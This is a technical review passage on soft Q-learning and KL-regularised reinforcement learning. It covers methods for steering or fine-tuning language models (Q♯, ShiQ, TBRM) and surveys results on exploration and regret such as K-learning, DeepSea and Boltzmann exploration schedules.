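Zhou and colleagues train a separate, smaller value model to predict how a language model's answers will turn out, while keeping the language model's weights fixed. As the language model writes, their method, Q♯, uses these predictions to raise or lower the probability of each possible next token. In some of their experiments, the value model had 1 billion parameters and the language model had 70 billion.

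To collect training data, the steered model generates the start of an answer, and the reference model takes over at a random point and finishes it. The value model learns to predict the final reward from the text so far. When answers are graded right or wrong, this is ordinary classification. Q♯ is designed to reach the same solution as soft Q-learning, but without soft backups. Its targets never depend on the value model's own estimates, so it avoids the instability that backups can cause in neural networks.

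Earlier methods such as CD steered a model with the plain expected reward of its completions. In the example with two methods, these values are 0.5 and 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the model would then choose A 93% of the time instead of 55.5%, moving further from the reference than the best trade-off requires. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, Q♯ was more accurate than CD and a similar method called VAS, while staying closer to the reference model. This supports using soft Q-values, but Q♯ also collects new data during training and predicts a distribution of rewards, while the other two learn averages from a fixed dataset.

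Another experiment tests whether steering can correct a shortcut that a model learned in earlier training. The model must write the path to a given goal in a graph where several paths lead out from a centre. Ordinary next-token training teaches it to pick the first step at random and then follow that path to its end, so with five paths it is right 20% of the time. REINFORCE and RPO, which adjust the model's weights, never did better than this random choice. Steering the model with Q♯ brought it close to perfect accuracy.

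CD did about as well as Q♯ here, so the soft Q-values did not cause the success. In this example, the chance of success after the first step is either 1 or 0, so the soft Q-value equals the plain expected reward and the two methods steer the model in the same way. The experiment does show that a separate value model can fix an error that some common training methods leave in place.

### Training the logits token by token

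Clavier, Grinsztajn and colleagues (2025) train the language model itself in *ShiQ*, using its logits as Q-values. They argue that applying soft Q-learning directly would work badly, for three main reasons.

For a language model, soft Q-learning with a target network would keep three large models in memory during training. It would also need two of them to generate text, because the best policy depends on the reference model's probabilities as well as the Q-values. ShiQ drops the target network and trains logits that already include the reference model's contribution, so the finished model can generate text on its own.

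The second problem is the starting point. Adding the same number to every logit in a state leaves the token probabilities unchanged, so earlier training had no reason to set the overall level of the logits correctly. In the soft Bellman equation, however, this level is the value of the state. Even if every reward were zero, so that the reference model was already optimal, the training loss would be positive and would push the logits around for nothing. ShiQ avoids this by learning only the change from the reference model's logits ℓ̄:

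τ[ℓ(s, a) − ℓ̄(s, a)] = r(s, a) + τ[v(s′) − v̄(s′)]

v and v̄ are the log-sum-exps of the two models' logits. If the reward is zero and the logits are unchanged, both sides are zero and training does not change the model.

The third problem is delay. If the reward comes only at the end, one-step backups in a table need 500 updates to carry it to the first token of a 500-token answer. ShiQ therefore adds up the one-step equations from each token to the end of the answer:

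τ[v(s) − v̄(s)] = Σ [ r − τ log(π/π̄) ]

The sum runs over the remaining tokens, and π and π̄ are the probabilities the two models give each one. The final reward now reaches every token in a single update. The equation holds along any possible answer, not just those the current model would write, so ShiQ can learn from old data without correcting for its source.

Clavier and colleagues first tested ShiQ in a 5-by-5 grid against DPO, which learns from pairs of answers with one marked as better, and CoPG, which compares the total rewards of two answers. When the only reward was 7 at the goal, all three methods learned to reach it. When they split the reward into 4 at a square on the way and 3 at the goal, only ShiQ consistently collected both.

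The results with language models fit the same pattern. All the models started from a 7-billion-parameter Cohere model. In tests of helpfulness and harmlessness, where the model gave a single answer and received one reward, ShiQ earned about as much reward as CoPG, and both did better than DPO. ShiQ had a clear advantage on BFCL-V3, which tests whether a model can call software functions correctly over several turns. There ShiQ was trained on the reward for each turn, while the other methods were trained on the total. Its lead may therefore come from this extra information, which ShiQ can use because it has an equation for each token. Clavier and colleagues did not compare ShiQ with PPO, which developers often use for this kind of training, and they trained only on fixed datasets.

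### One equation for a whole answer

Yuan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Trajectory Bellman Residual Minimization*, use a simpler loss, with only one equation per answer. Their method, TBRM, adds up the errors in the soft Bellman equation over all the tokens and squares the total. The logit of a token equals the value of its state plus the token's log-probability, so the values at all the later states cancel. What remains is

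[ V(s₁) + log π(y) − log π̄(y) − R/τ ]²

where s₁ is the prompt, V(s₁) is the log-sum-exp of the logits for the first token, y is the whole answer and R is its reward. Apart from the correction for the starting level of the logits, this is ShiQ's equation for the first token alone. TBRM needs no separate network to estimate values, no reward for individual tokens and only one answer per prompt, though it still uses the reference model to compute π̄(y).

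Errors at different tokens can cancel in the total, so an answer can have zero loss even if the equation fails at some tokens. Yuan and colleagues prove that a small loss is still enough for a good policy if the data cover the relevant states well and the network can represent the optimal soft Q-values exactly.

They trained two versions of Qwen2.5-Math on about 17,400 maths problems and tested them on six other sets. They compared TBRM with PPO and with GRPO, which samples several answers to each prompt and rewards those that score above the group's average. The table gives the average accuracy over the six test sets.

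| Method | Answers per prompt in training | 1.5 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 23.8% | 25.8% |
| PPO | 1 | 32.9% | 41.9% |
| TBRM | 1 | 33.8% | 42.9% |
| GRPO | 4 | 34.6% | 44.1% |
| TBRM | 4 | 35.3% | 45.4% |

TBRM led by about one percentage point in each matched comparison, while every method gained at least nine points over the untrained model. The published scores don't include a margin of error for variation between training runs, so this small lead is weak evidence that TBRM is more accurate. On the 2024 AIME, a hard 30-problem math competition, the larger model scored 30.5% with TBRM and 28.9% with GRPO, a difference of about half a problem.

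TBRM's computational benefits are clearer. With one answer per prompt, it used a third less memory than PPO and trained 1.3 times as fast. It was also 3.1 times as fast as GRPO with four answers per prompt, but its accuracy was about one point lower.

The similar scores are not surprising, because the answers in these experiments always came from the current model. In that case, by Schulman and colleagues' equivalence, TBRM's average update is a policy-gradient step plus a correction to the estimated value of the prompt. The experiments therefore compare a simple form of policy gradient with two more elaborate ones. They do not test TBRM's theoretical advantage, its ability to learn from answers written by other models.

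The softness had little effect because the temperature was only 0.002. If a correct answer earns a reward of 1, that reward offsets a divergence of 500 from the reference model, or about 0.24 per token of a 2,048-token answer. At this temperature, the optimal policy is essentially the reference model restricted to its correct answers. Even if the reference model succeeds only once in a thousand attempts, a policy can succeed almost every time with a divergence of about 7. A network that met the theorem's condition would therefore solve nearly every problem. The trained model solves less than a third of the AIME problems, so it does not meet the condition.

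*Bellman-Consistent Trajectory RL for LLM Arithmetic Reasoning* (2026) builds on TBRM and credits it with avoiding the double sampling problem. This problem arises when the next state is random, because a squared error computed from one sample then also penalises the randomness of the next state's value. An unbiased gradient needs two independent samples of the next state after the same action. But in plain text generation, each token fixes the next state, so a loss for each token would also avoid the problem. The practical advantage of using the whole answer is that the method needs only the final reward. The problem would return if the model's actions had random results, such as when it queries a website whose contents change.

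## Exploration: where soft Q-learning has no regret guarantee

An agent in an unfamiliar environment must divide its time between actions that look good and actions it knows little about. Soft Q-learning chooses actions at random, with probabilities that depend only on its value estimates. This works well when rewards are easy to find. But in some very small problems, it takes exponentially long to find the best behavior, and there is no useful worst-case bound on the reward it loses in the meantime.

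### Regret in one environment and in many

Regret compares the agent with one that knew the best policy from the start. Over N runs of a task, called episodes, it is

Regret = Σ [ V* − reward earned in episode k ]

where V* is the expected total reward of the best policy, and the sum is averaged over chance.

Zero regret in a single environment does not show that a method can learn, because a program that always chooses the left door has zero regret wherever the left door is correct. *Making Sense of Reinforcement Learning and Probabilistic Inference* (O'Donoghue, Osband and Ionescu, 2020) therefore defines regret over a family of environments. Bayes regret is the average regret across the family, weighted by each environment's prior probability. Worst-case regret is the largest regret in any environment in the family.

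How fast regret grows matters more than its size after any one episode. If regret grows linearly with the number of episodes, the average regret per episode stays constant. If it grows as the square root, quadrupling the number of episodes only doubles the total regret, so the average goes to zero.

### What a soft Q-value leaves out

Suppose the robot has tried the left door once and the right door a thousand times, and has earned an average of 0.5 from each. Both doors have the same estimated value, so a Boltzmann policy picks them equally often. But the robot would learn much more from trying the left door again than from trying the right door again.

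The uncertainty about the left door is epistemic, meaning that more data would remove it. Neither the Q-value nor the entropy bonus measures this uncertainty. The bonus depends on the action probabilities, not on how often the agent has tried each action, so visiting a state more often does not by itself shrink the bonus.

### One unknown action

O'Donoghue and colleagues show the consequences in a problem with one state and one choice per episode. Action 1 always gives a reward of 1. Action 2 also gives a fixed reward, but the agent does not know whether it is 2 or −2, and both are equally likely. The remaining actions give a reward of 0.999.

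Trying action 2 once shows the agent which environment it is in. If the reward is 2, the agent should keep taking action 2, and its regret is 0. If the reward is −2, it should return to action 1, and its regret is 3. The average regret over the two environments is 1.5. No method has a worst-case regret below 3, and none has a lower average when there are more than six episodes.

Thompson sampling, which William Thompson proposed in 1933, comes close to this with less computation in larger problems. Before each episode, the agent draws one environment at random according to its current beliefs and acts as if it were the true one. Here it tries action 2 with probability ½ in each episode until it learns whether the action is good. If action 2 is good, the agent wastes one episode on average before trying it, for an expected regret of 1. If action 2 is bad, the agent eventually tries it and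 incurs a regret of 3. The average regret over the two cases is 2.

A soft agent chooses actions using only their expected rewards, and action 2 has an expected reward of zero. With 100 actions and β = 5, the exponential weights of the other 99 actions add up to about 14,620, while action 2 has a weight of 1. The agent therefore tries action 2 about once in 15,000 episodes. If action 2 is the good one, the agent loses about 1 unit of reward per episode until it first tries that action.

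| Method | Chance of trying the unknown action first | Average regret |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes-optimal | 100% | 1.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 50% | 2 |
| K-learning | over 90% | at most 2.2 |
| Soft Q-learning | about 1 in 15,000 (100 actions, β = 5) | grows with the number of actions |

K-learning modifies soft Q-learning to account for uncertainty. For soft Q-learning itself, O'Donoghue and colleagues report that regret grows linearly with the number of actions at best, when β is close to zero and the agent picks at random, and typically grows exponentially when β is positive. In this problem, the exponential factor comes from β, not the number of actions. The expected wait for action 2 is roughly (n − 1) exp(β) episodes, so doubling the number of actions roughly doubles the wait, while raising β from 5 to 10 makes it about 148 times as long.

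If β stays at 5, the agent keeps losing about 0.4 per episode even after it finds the good action. The exponential for action 2 is then about 22,026, so the agent picks that action only 60% of the time.

### DeepSea

Many tasks give no reward until the agent has made a sequence of choices. DeepSea, a test problem that Ian Osband and colleagues introduced in 2017, isolates this difficulty. The agent starts in the top left corner of a square grid. At each step it moves one column left or right and drops one row. The only positive reward, averaging 1, is in the bottom right corner, and the agent reaches it only by moving right every time. Each move to the right gives a small negative reward on average.

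Every state has two actions and every episode has the same length, so the entropy bonus is equal along all paths and cannot guide the agent towards the reward. Before it finds the reward, the agent learns only that moving right carries a small penalty. At a moderate temperature, this penalty has little effect and the agent chooses both actions with nearly equal probability. An unbroken run to the right then takes about 2^(L−1) episodes on average on a grid of depth L, which is 32 episodes at depth 6, 8,192 at depth 14 and about 560 trillion at depth 50.

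O'Donoghue (2021), in *Variational Bayesian Reinforcement Learning with Regret Bounds*, compared nine methods on grids up to depth 50, with five runs each. A grid counted as solved once the method had reached the reward in at least 10% of its episodes so far. Within 100,000 episodes, ε-greedy Q-learning with ε = 0.1 solved no grid deeper than 6, and soft Q-learning with τ = 0.05 solved none deeper than 14. K-learning and Thompson sampling scaled far better and needed the fewest episodes.

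Soft Q-learning got further than ε-greedy because it chooses actions with nearly equal estimated values about equally often. Once an ε-greedy agent estimates that moving right is slightly worse, it moves right only 5% of the time, through random exploration.

At depth 50, the soft agent had not crossed half the grid after 1,000 episodes. Random moves left and right mostly cancel, so an agent moving at random is typically only six or seven columns from its starting wall after 50 steps. The K-learning agent had not found the reward after 300 episodes either, but its values were already high in the unvisited corner. It reached the reward soon afterwards and was collecting it consistently by episode 1,000.

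O'Donoghue and colleagues had found the same pattern with neural networks. They gave variants of DQN an image of the agent's position and a network with one hidden layer of 50 units. Soft Q-learning, at a temperature of 0.01, again needed exponentially many episodes, while K-learning and a method based on Thompson sampling handled large grids. Those two methods estimated uncertainty from the disagreement among a group of networks. This took more computation per step, but extra computation alone would not direct a soft agent's exploration.

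Tarbouriech, Lattimore and O'Donoghue (2023), in *Probabilistic Inference in Reinforcement Learning Done Right*, illustrate the problem with a chain of L states. At each state the agent can leave with zero reward or move on with a tiny negative reward, and the last state gives a reward of 1 or −1 with equal probability. The best method reaches the end in its first episode, and Thompson sampling needs two episodes on average. They calculate that soft Q-learning needs on the order of 2^L episodes, because it is equally likely to leave or move on at each state.

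That equal split depends on which actions the designer makes available after the agent leaves the chain. If the agent still has two actions with no effect at each remaining step, the entropy bonuses for staying and leaving are equal and the calculation holds. If leaving ends the episode, the log-sum-exp backup adds a bonus for staying in the chain. The soft agent then takes each of the L paths with about equal probability, so it reaches the end about once in L episodes. The entropy bonus can therefore help an agent explore, but only when the unknown reward happens to be where the agent has more choices.

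### Why lowering the temperature is not enough

Tarbouriech and colleagues write that soft Q-learning "ignores epistemic uncertainty and thus suffers linear regret". A fixed temperature causes linear regret even without uncertainty. In the one-unknown-action problem, for example, the agent keeps losing 0.4 per episode after it has found the best action. Lowering the temperature as learning proceeds can address this, but soft Q-learning's lack of any measure of uncertainty then becomes the main problem.

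*Boltzmann Exploration Done Right* (Cesa-Bianchi et al., 2017) studies this remedy in bandit problems, where an agent repeatedly chooses among the same actions and each gives a random reward. The agent picks each action with probability proportional to exp(βₜ × the action's average reward so far), where βₜ may change from round to round.

If βₜ rises too slowly, the agent keeps choosing worse actions after it has identified the best one. Let Δ be the difference in average reward between two actions. Even an agent that knows both averages exactly needs βₜ to grow at least as fast as log(tΔ²)/Δ to keep its regret near the best possible rate.

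If βₜ rises too quickly, one unlucky result can make the agent abandon the better action forever. Suppose one action always pays 0.5, and a better one pays 1 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 0. The agent tries each once, and 40% of the time the better action pays 0. If that happens and βₜ = 4 log t, the chance of trying it again in round t is less than 1/t². These chances add up to less than 0.4 from the third round onwards, so there is at least a 24% chance overall that the agent never returns to the better action and loses an average of 0.1 in every later round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that this kind of linear regret can occur whenever βₜ exceeds 2 log t from the start.

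In this example Δ is 0.1, so the agent eventually needs a βₜ of about 10 log t, five times the rate that is already dangerous at the beginning. A schedule can meet both requirements by keeping βₜ at 1 for a long time and then raising it sharply. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues prove that one such schedule has regret of order n log T/Δ² over T rounds. They call it non-monotone, although βₜ never falls. The schedule's use is limited more seriously by the need to know Δ and T in advance. In this example, with a million rounds, it keeps βₜ at 1 for about the first 120,000.

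Trying every action infinitely often, as tabular convergence theorems require, does not guarantee low regret. An older schedule by Satinder Singh and colleagues gives each action a probability of at least 1/t in round t, but Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues point out that its regret can still grow almost linearly.

Their own solution gives each action a separate amount of randomness. Drawing from a Boltzmann policy is equivalent to adding random noise from a Gumbel distribution to each value, with the same spread 1/β for every action, and taking the largest result. Boltzmann–Gumbel exploration instead picks the action with the largest

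average reward + (C/√m) × Gumbel noise

where m is the number of times the agent has tried the action and C is a constant. An action it has tried once gets noise with spread C, while one it has tried 10,000 times gets noise with spread C/100. In the example, the unlucky better action therefore keeps a substantial chance of another try. The regret is at most of order n log²T/Δ when the gaps are at least Δ, and of order √(nT) log n whatever the gaps. The agent does not need to know the gaps or the number of rounds.

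*Almost Boltzmann Exploration* (2019) keeps the Boltzmann rule but adds periods of pure exploration that lengthen over time. This reduces the regret bound to order n log^(1+α) T, where the designer chooses α > 0. Unlike the plain Boltzmann rule, both methods include exploration that does not depend on an action's estimated value.

### K-learning

K-learning extends the same repair to tasks with many steps. It keeps the log-sum-exp backup and the Boltzmann policy of soft Q-learning, but adds a bonus for rarely tried actions and a schedule for the temperature:

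K(s, a) = r̄(s, a) + (σ² + (L − l)²)/(2τm) + Σ P̄(s′ | s, a) τ log Σ exp(K(s′, b)/τ)

Here r̄ and P̄ are the agent's current estimates of the average reward and the transition probabilities, σ is the size of the noise in the rewards, L is the number of steps in an episode, and l is the current step. The count m is the number of times the agent has taken action a in state s at that step, or one if it never has.

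The bonus comes from treating the agent as risk-seeking. For an unknown value Q, O'Donoghue uses τ log E[exp(Q/τ)], where E is the average over the agent's beliefs. If those beliefs follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance v, this equals μ + v/(2τ), and the second term is the bonus. The variance and the bonus both fall roughly in proportion to 1/m as data accumulate.

For the unknown action that pays 2 or −2, the formula gives 1.86 at β = 5, while the expected reward is 0. With 100 actions and the same β, using 1.86 instead of 0 raises the chance of trying the action from about 1 in 15,000 to 43%. K-learning also chooses β, and O'Donoghue and colleagues report a probability of 94% at a β of about 10.2. After one try, the agent knows what the action pays and takes the better action.

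Like the soft Bellman equation, K-learning averages over random next states outside the logarithm, so it does not overvalue actions that might reach a good state by chance. Its value estimates are optimistic only because of uncertainty about the environment, which more data can reduce.

The backup then carries the bonus to earlier states. In DeepSea, the unvisited corner has a high K-value, which raises the value of the state before it, and so on back to the start. The agent therefore has a reason to move right many steps before it reaches anything new.

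The falling temperature has a different purpose, which a task with a single state shows most easily. The K-values are high enough that their log-sum-exp is at least the expected value of the best action. The identity behind the log-sum-exp then bounds the expected regret in one episode by the average bonus under the policy plus τ times the policy's entropy. The bonuses for each action shrink in proportion to 1, ½, ⅓ and so on, so their total over T episodes is proportional to (n log T)/τ. The entropy terms add up to at most τT log n. Lowering τ increases the first total and reduces the second. Their sum is smallest when τ falls roughly as 1/√T, which gives a regret bound proportional to √(nT), apart from logarithms.

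For tasks with many steps, O'Donoghue proves that the Bayes regret is at most

2 √[ (σ² + L²) L S n T log n (1 + log(T/L)) ]

where S is the number of states and T is now the total number of steps. This matches the best known bound for Thompson sampling, up to logarithms, and is within a factor of about √L of the lowest regret that any method can guarantee. The proof assumes average rewards between 0 and 1 and a prior that treats each reward and each set of transition probabilities as independent. If the prior is wrong, the regret is larger by a constant factor, as long as the prior does not rule out the true environment.

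The bound is loose but still informative. For a DeepSea grid of depth 50 with σ = 1, it falls below a loss of one per episode only after about 44 billion episodes, whereas K-learning needed fewer than 1,000 to collect the reward consistently. But 44 billion is far below the 560 trillion episodes that choosing actions by coin toss would take, and the difference grows rapidly with depth.

Soft Q-learning has neither the bonus nor the temperature schedule, and the regret proof needs both. Without the bonus, the K-values could fall below the true values, and the first step of the proof would fail. The schedule is needed because the entropy terms alone would allow linear regret if the temperature were fixed.

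K-learning needs a table of visit counts and an estimate of every transition probability, and neither is feasible for a game played from screen images. The neural version replaces the counts with the disagreement between networks, and the regret bound does not apply to this version.

### Tasks where exploration is not the bottleneck

Soft methods nevertheless produce strong results on robots and in many games. O'Donoghue and colleagues acknowledge that such methods can perform "extremely well in domains where efficient exploration is not a bottleneck". They add that the methods are easy to implement and work well with neural networks.

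Haarnoja and colleagues claimed that entropy improves exploration, and their swimmer and maze results support this for the tasks they tested. In those tasks, the entropy bonus kept several options open, and the swimming robot earned reward for almost any movement, so it did not need to find a long sequence of unrewarded actions. DeepSea does not reward progress along the way, and keeping several options open does not help when the important one looks slightly worse than the rest.

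Soft Q-learning solved DeepSea grids more than twice as deep as ε-greedy did, so it can explore better than a common baseline and still need exponential time. The Atari agent BTR's failure in Montezuma's Revenge fits this pattern.

A temperature high enough for exploration can also hurt performance on other tasks. O'Donoghue and colleagues ran their neural agents on a wider set of small tasks and chose the soft agent's temperature based on its performance on DeepSea. The soft agent did much worse than the other two agents on the exploration tasks, and also did poorly on some basic tasks with more actions. They attribute the poor results on those basic tasks to too many random choices.

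Tarbouriech and colleagues measured what directed exploration adds in ordinary games. Their agent, VAPOR-lite, receives a bonus for uncertainty and weights each action's contribution to the entropy by its uncertainty about that action. On 57 Atari games, with five runs each, it matched the best median score of the same agent with a fixed entropy bonus in about two-thirds as many frames. This gain is useful but much smaller than the exponential differences on DeepSea, which suggests that exploration is not the main obstacle in a typical Atari game.

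### Logarithmic regret against a softer target

Recent papers prove that learning with a penalty for departing from a reference policy can have regret that grows only as log T. These papers measure regret against the regularised optimum, the stochastic policy with the best combination of reward and penalty, so their results don't contradict those above.

*Logarithmic Regret for Online KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2025) proves a logarithmic regret bound for single decisions and for tasks with many steps. The many-step algorithm uses the log-sum-exp backup with a reference policy and adds a bonus for uncertain actions, much like K-learning at a fixed temperature. The bound does not require existing data to cover the important actions, but it does require that the chosen class of functions can represent the optimal values and the result of every backup, which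 is a strong condition for a neural network. The bound grows in proportion to β.

Logarithmic regret is possible because the shortfall under this measure grows with the square of small estimation errors. For a single decision, the agent's shortfall is exactly τD(π‖π*), where π is its policy and π* is now the regularised optimum. If its value estimates are wrong by a small amount e, this divergence is proportional to (e/τ)², so the shortfall is proportional to βe². After m tries of an action, e² is about 1/m, and summing 1/m over T rounds gives log T. Under the ordinary measure, an error of e can make the agent choose an action that is worse by about e. The typical error is 1/√m, which sums to √T.

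But an agent can have no regret against the regularised optimum and keep losing reward forever. In the hall with doors worth 1 and 0, with a uniform reference policy and τ = 0.5, a robot that follows the regularised optimum exactly takes the wrong door about 12% of the time. It has zero regularised regret, yet loses about 119,000 units of reward over a million trips.

Ji, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Near-Optimal Regret for KL-Regularized Multi-Armed Bandits*, make the same point and show how the regularised regret in bandit problems depends on the temperature. Their algorithm also adds a bonus for rarely tried actions. When β is below √(T/n), the regret is at most of order βn log²T. When β is higher, the penalty hardly matters and the regret grows as √(nT), as in ordinary bandit problems. They prove nearly matching lower bounds in both cases, so a better algorithm could improve only the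 logarithmic factors.

A bound on regularised regret also yields one on true regret. With a uniform reference policy, the penalty for always taking the best action is τ log n per round, so

true regret ≤ regularised regret + τT log n

If τ is proportional to √(n/T), both terms are of order √(nT), ignoring logarithmic factors. The algorithm of Ji and colleagues therefore has a useful guarantee for true reward if the designer sets the temperature low enough for the planned number of rounds. This guarantee relies on the same two additions as K-learning, a bonus for uncertainty and a temperature that suits the amount of data.

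### Logarithmic regret without a bonus

Wu, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF*, drop the bonus. They study training language models from human preferences, where the data show which of two answers a person prefers. The agent fits a model to these preferences, then draws one answer in each pair from the resulting soft policy and the other from the reference policy. Wu and colleagues prove that the regularised regret grows only as log T.

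The proof relies on the penalty to ensure that the agent never stops trying any answer the reference policy would give. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, the regularised optimum gives each answer at least exp(−β) times its probability under the reference policy. However, the bound contains a factor of exp(β), compared with β in the bound of Zhao and colleagues. In the experiments β was 1, so this factor was only 2.7, and the method did almost as well as versions with a bonus. At β = 10 the factor is about 22,000. Yuan and colleagues trained models on maths problems at a temperature of 0.002 (β = 500), where the factor has more than 200 digits.

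This factor also makes the conversion to true reward much weaker. To keep exp(β) manageable, β can grow only in proportion to log T, so the term τT log n shrinks only to the order of T/log T. With ten actions, a million rounds and β = ½ log T, that term alone allows a loss of 0.33 per round. Cesa-Bianchi and colleagues found a similar limit on β for Boltzmann exploration, where a β above 2 log t from the start can lead to permanent mistakes.

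Kang (2026), in *Demystifying the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Greedy Alignment Methods*, proves an even stronger result for a similar method, again without a bonus. Total regret stays below a constant however long learning lasts. This "temperature-zero regret" counts only the loss from the answer the learned reward model ranks highest, not the reward lost through the random answers the agent gives while collecting feedback. In the hall, a robot that ranks the left door first has zero regret by this measure, even while it carries 12% of its parcels to the right door. Kang also assumes that the best answer to each prompt leads all others by at least a fixed margin, and that the class of reward models contains the true one.

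The measure suits a developer who trains a reward model on random answers and then uses it to select the best answer, but not a robot for which every mistake during learning causes a loss.

| Result | Bonus for uncertainty | Regret measured against | Growth with T |
|---|---|---|---|
| O'Donoghue (K-learning) | yes | true optimum, averaged over a prior | √T |
| Zhao and colleagues | yes | regularised optimum | log T |
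| Ji and colleagues | yes | regularised optimum | log²T, or √T at low temperatures |
| Wu and colleagues | no | regularised optimum | log T, with a factor of exp(β) |
| Kang | no | best answer, top-ranked answer only | constant |

None of these results requires a dataset that already covers the good actions, because the agent collects its own data, but learning from a fixed dataset does require this coverage. In *On the Optimal Sample Complexity of Offline Multi-Armed Bandits with KL Regularization* (2026), the error after N samples is of order βSnC/N when the penalty is strong and √(SnC/N) when it is weak, where S is the number of different situations and C measures how poorly the data cover the actions of the regularised optimum. The paper proves that no method can do much better in either case. If the data leave out an action that the optimum needs, a soft backup cannot replace the missing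 information, and an agent that learns only from that dataset cannot collect it.
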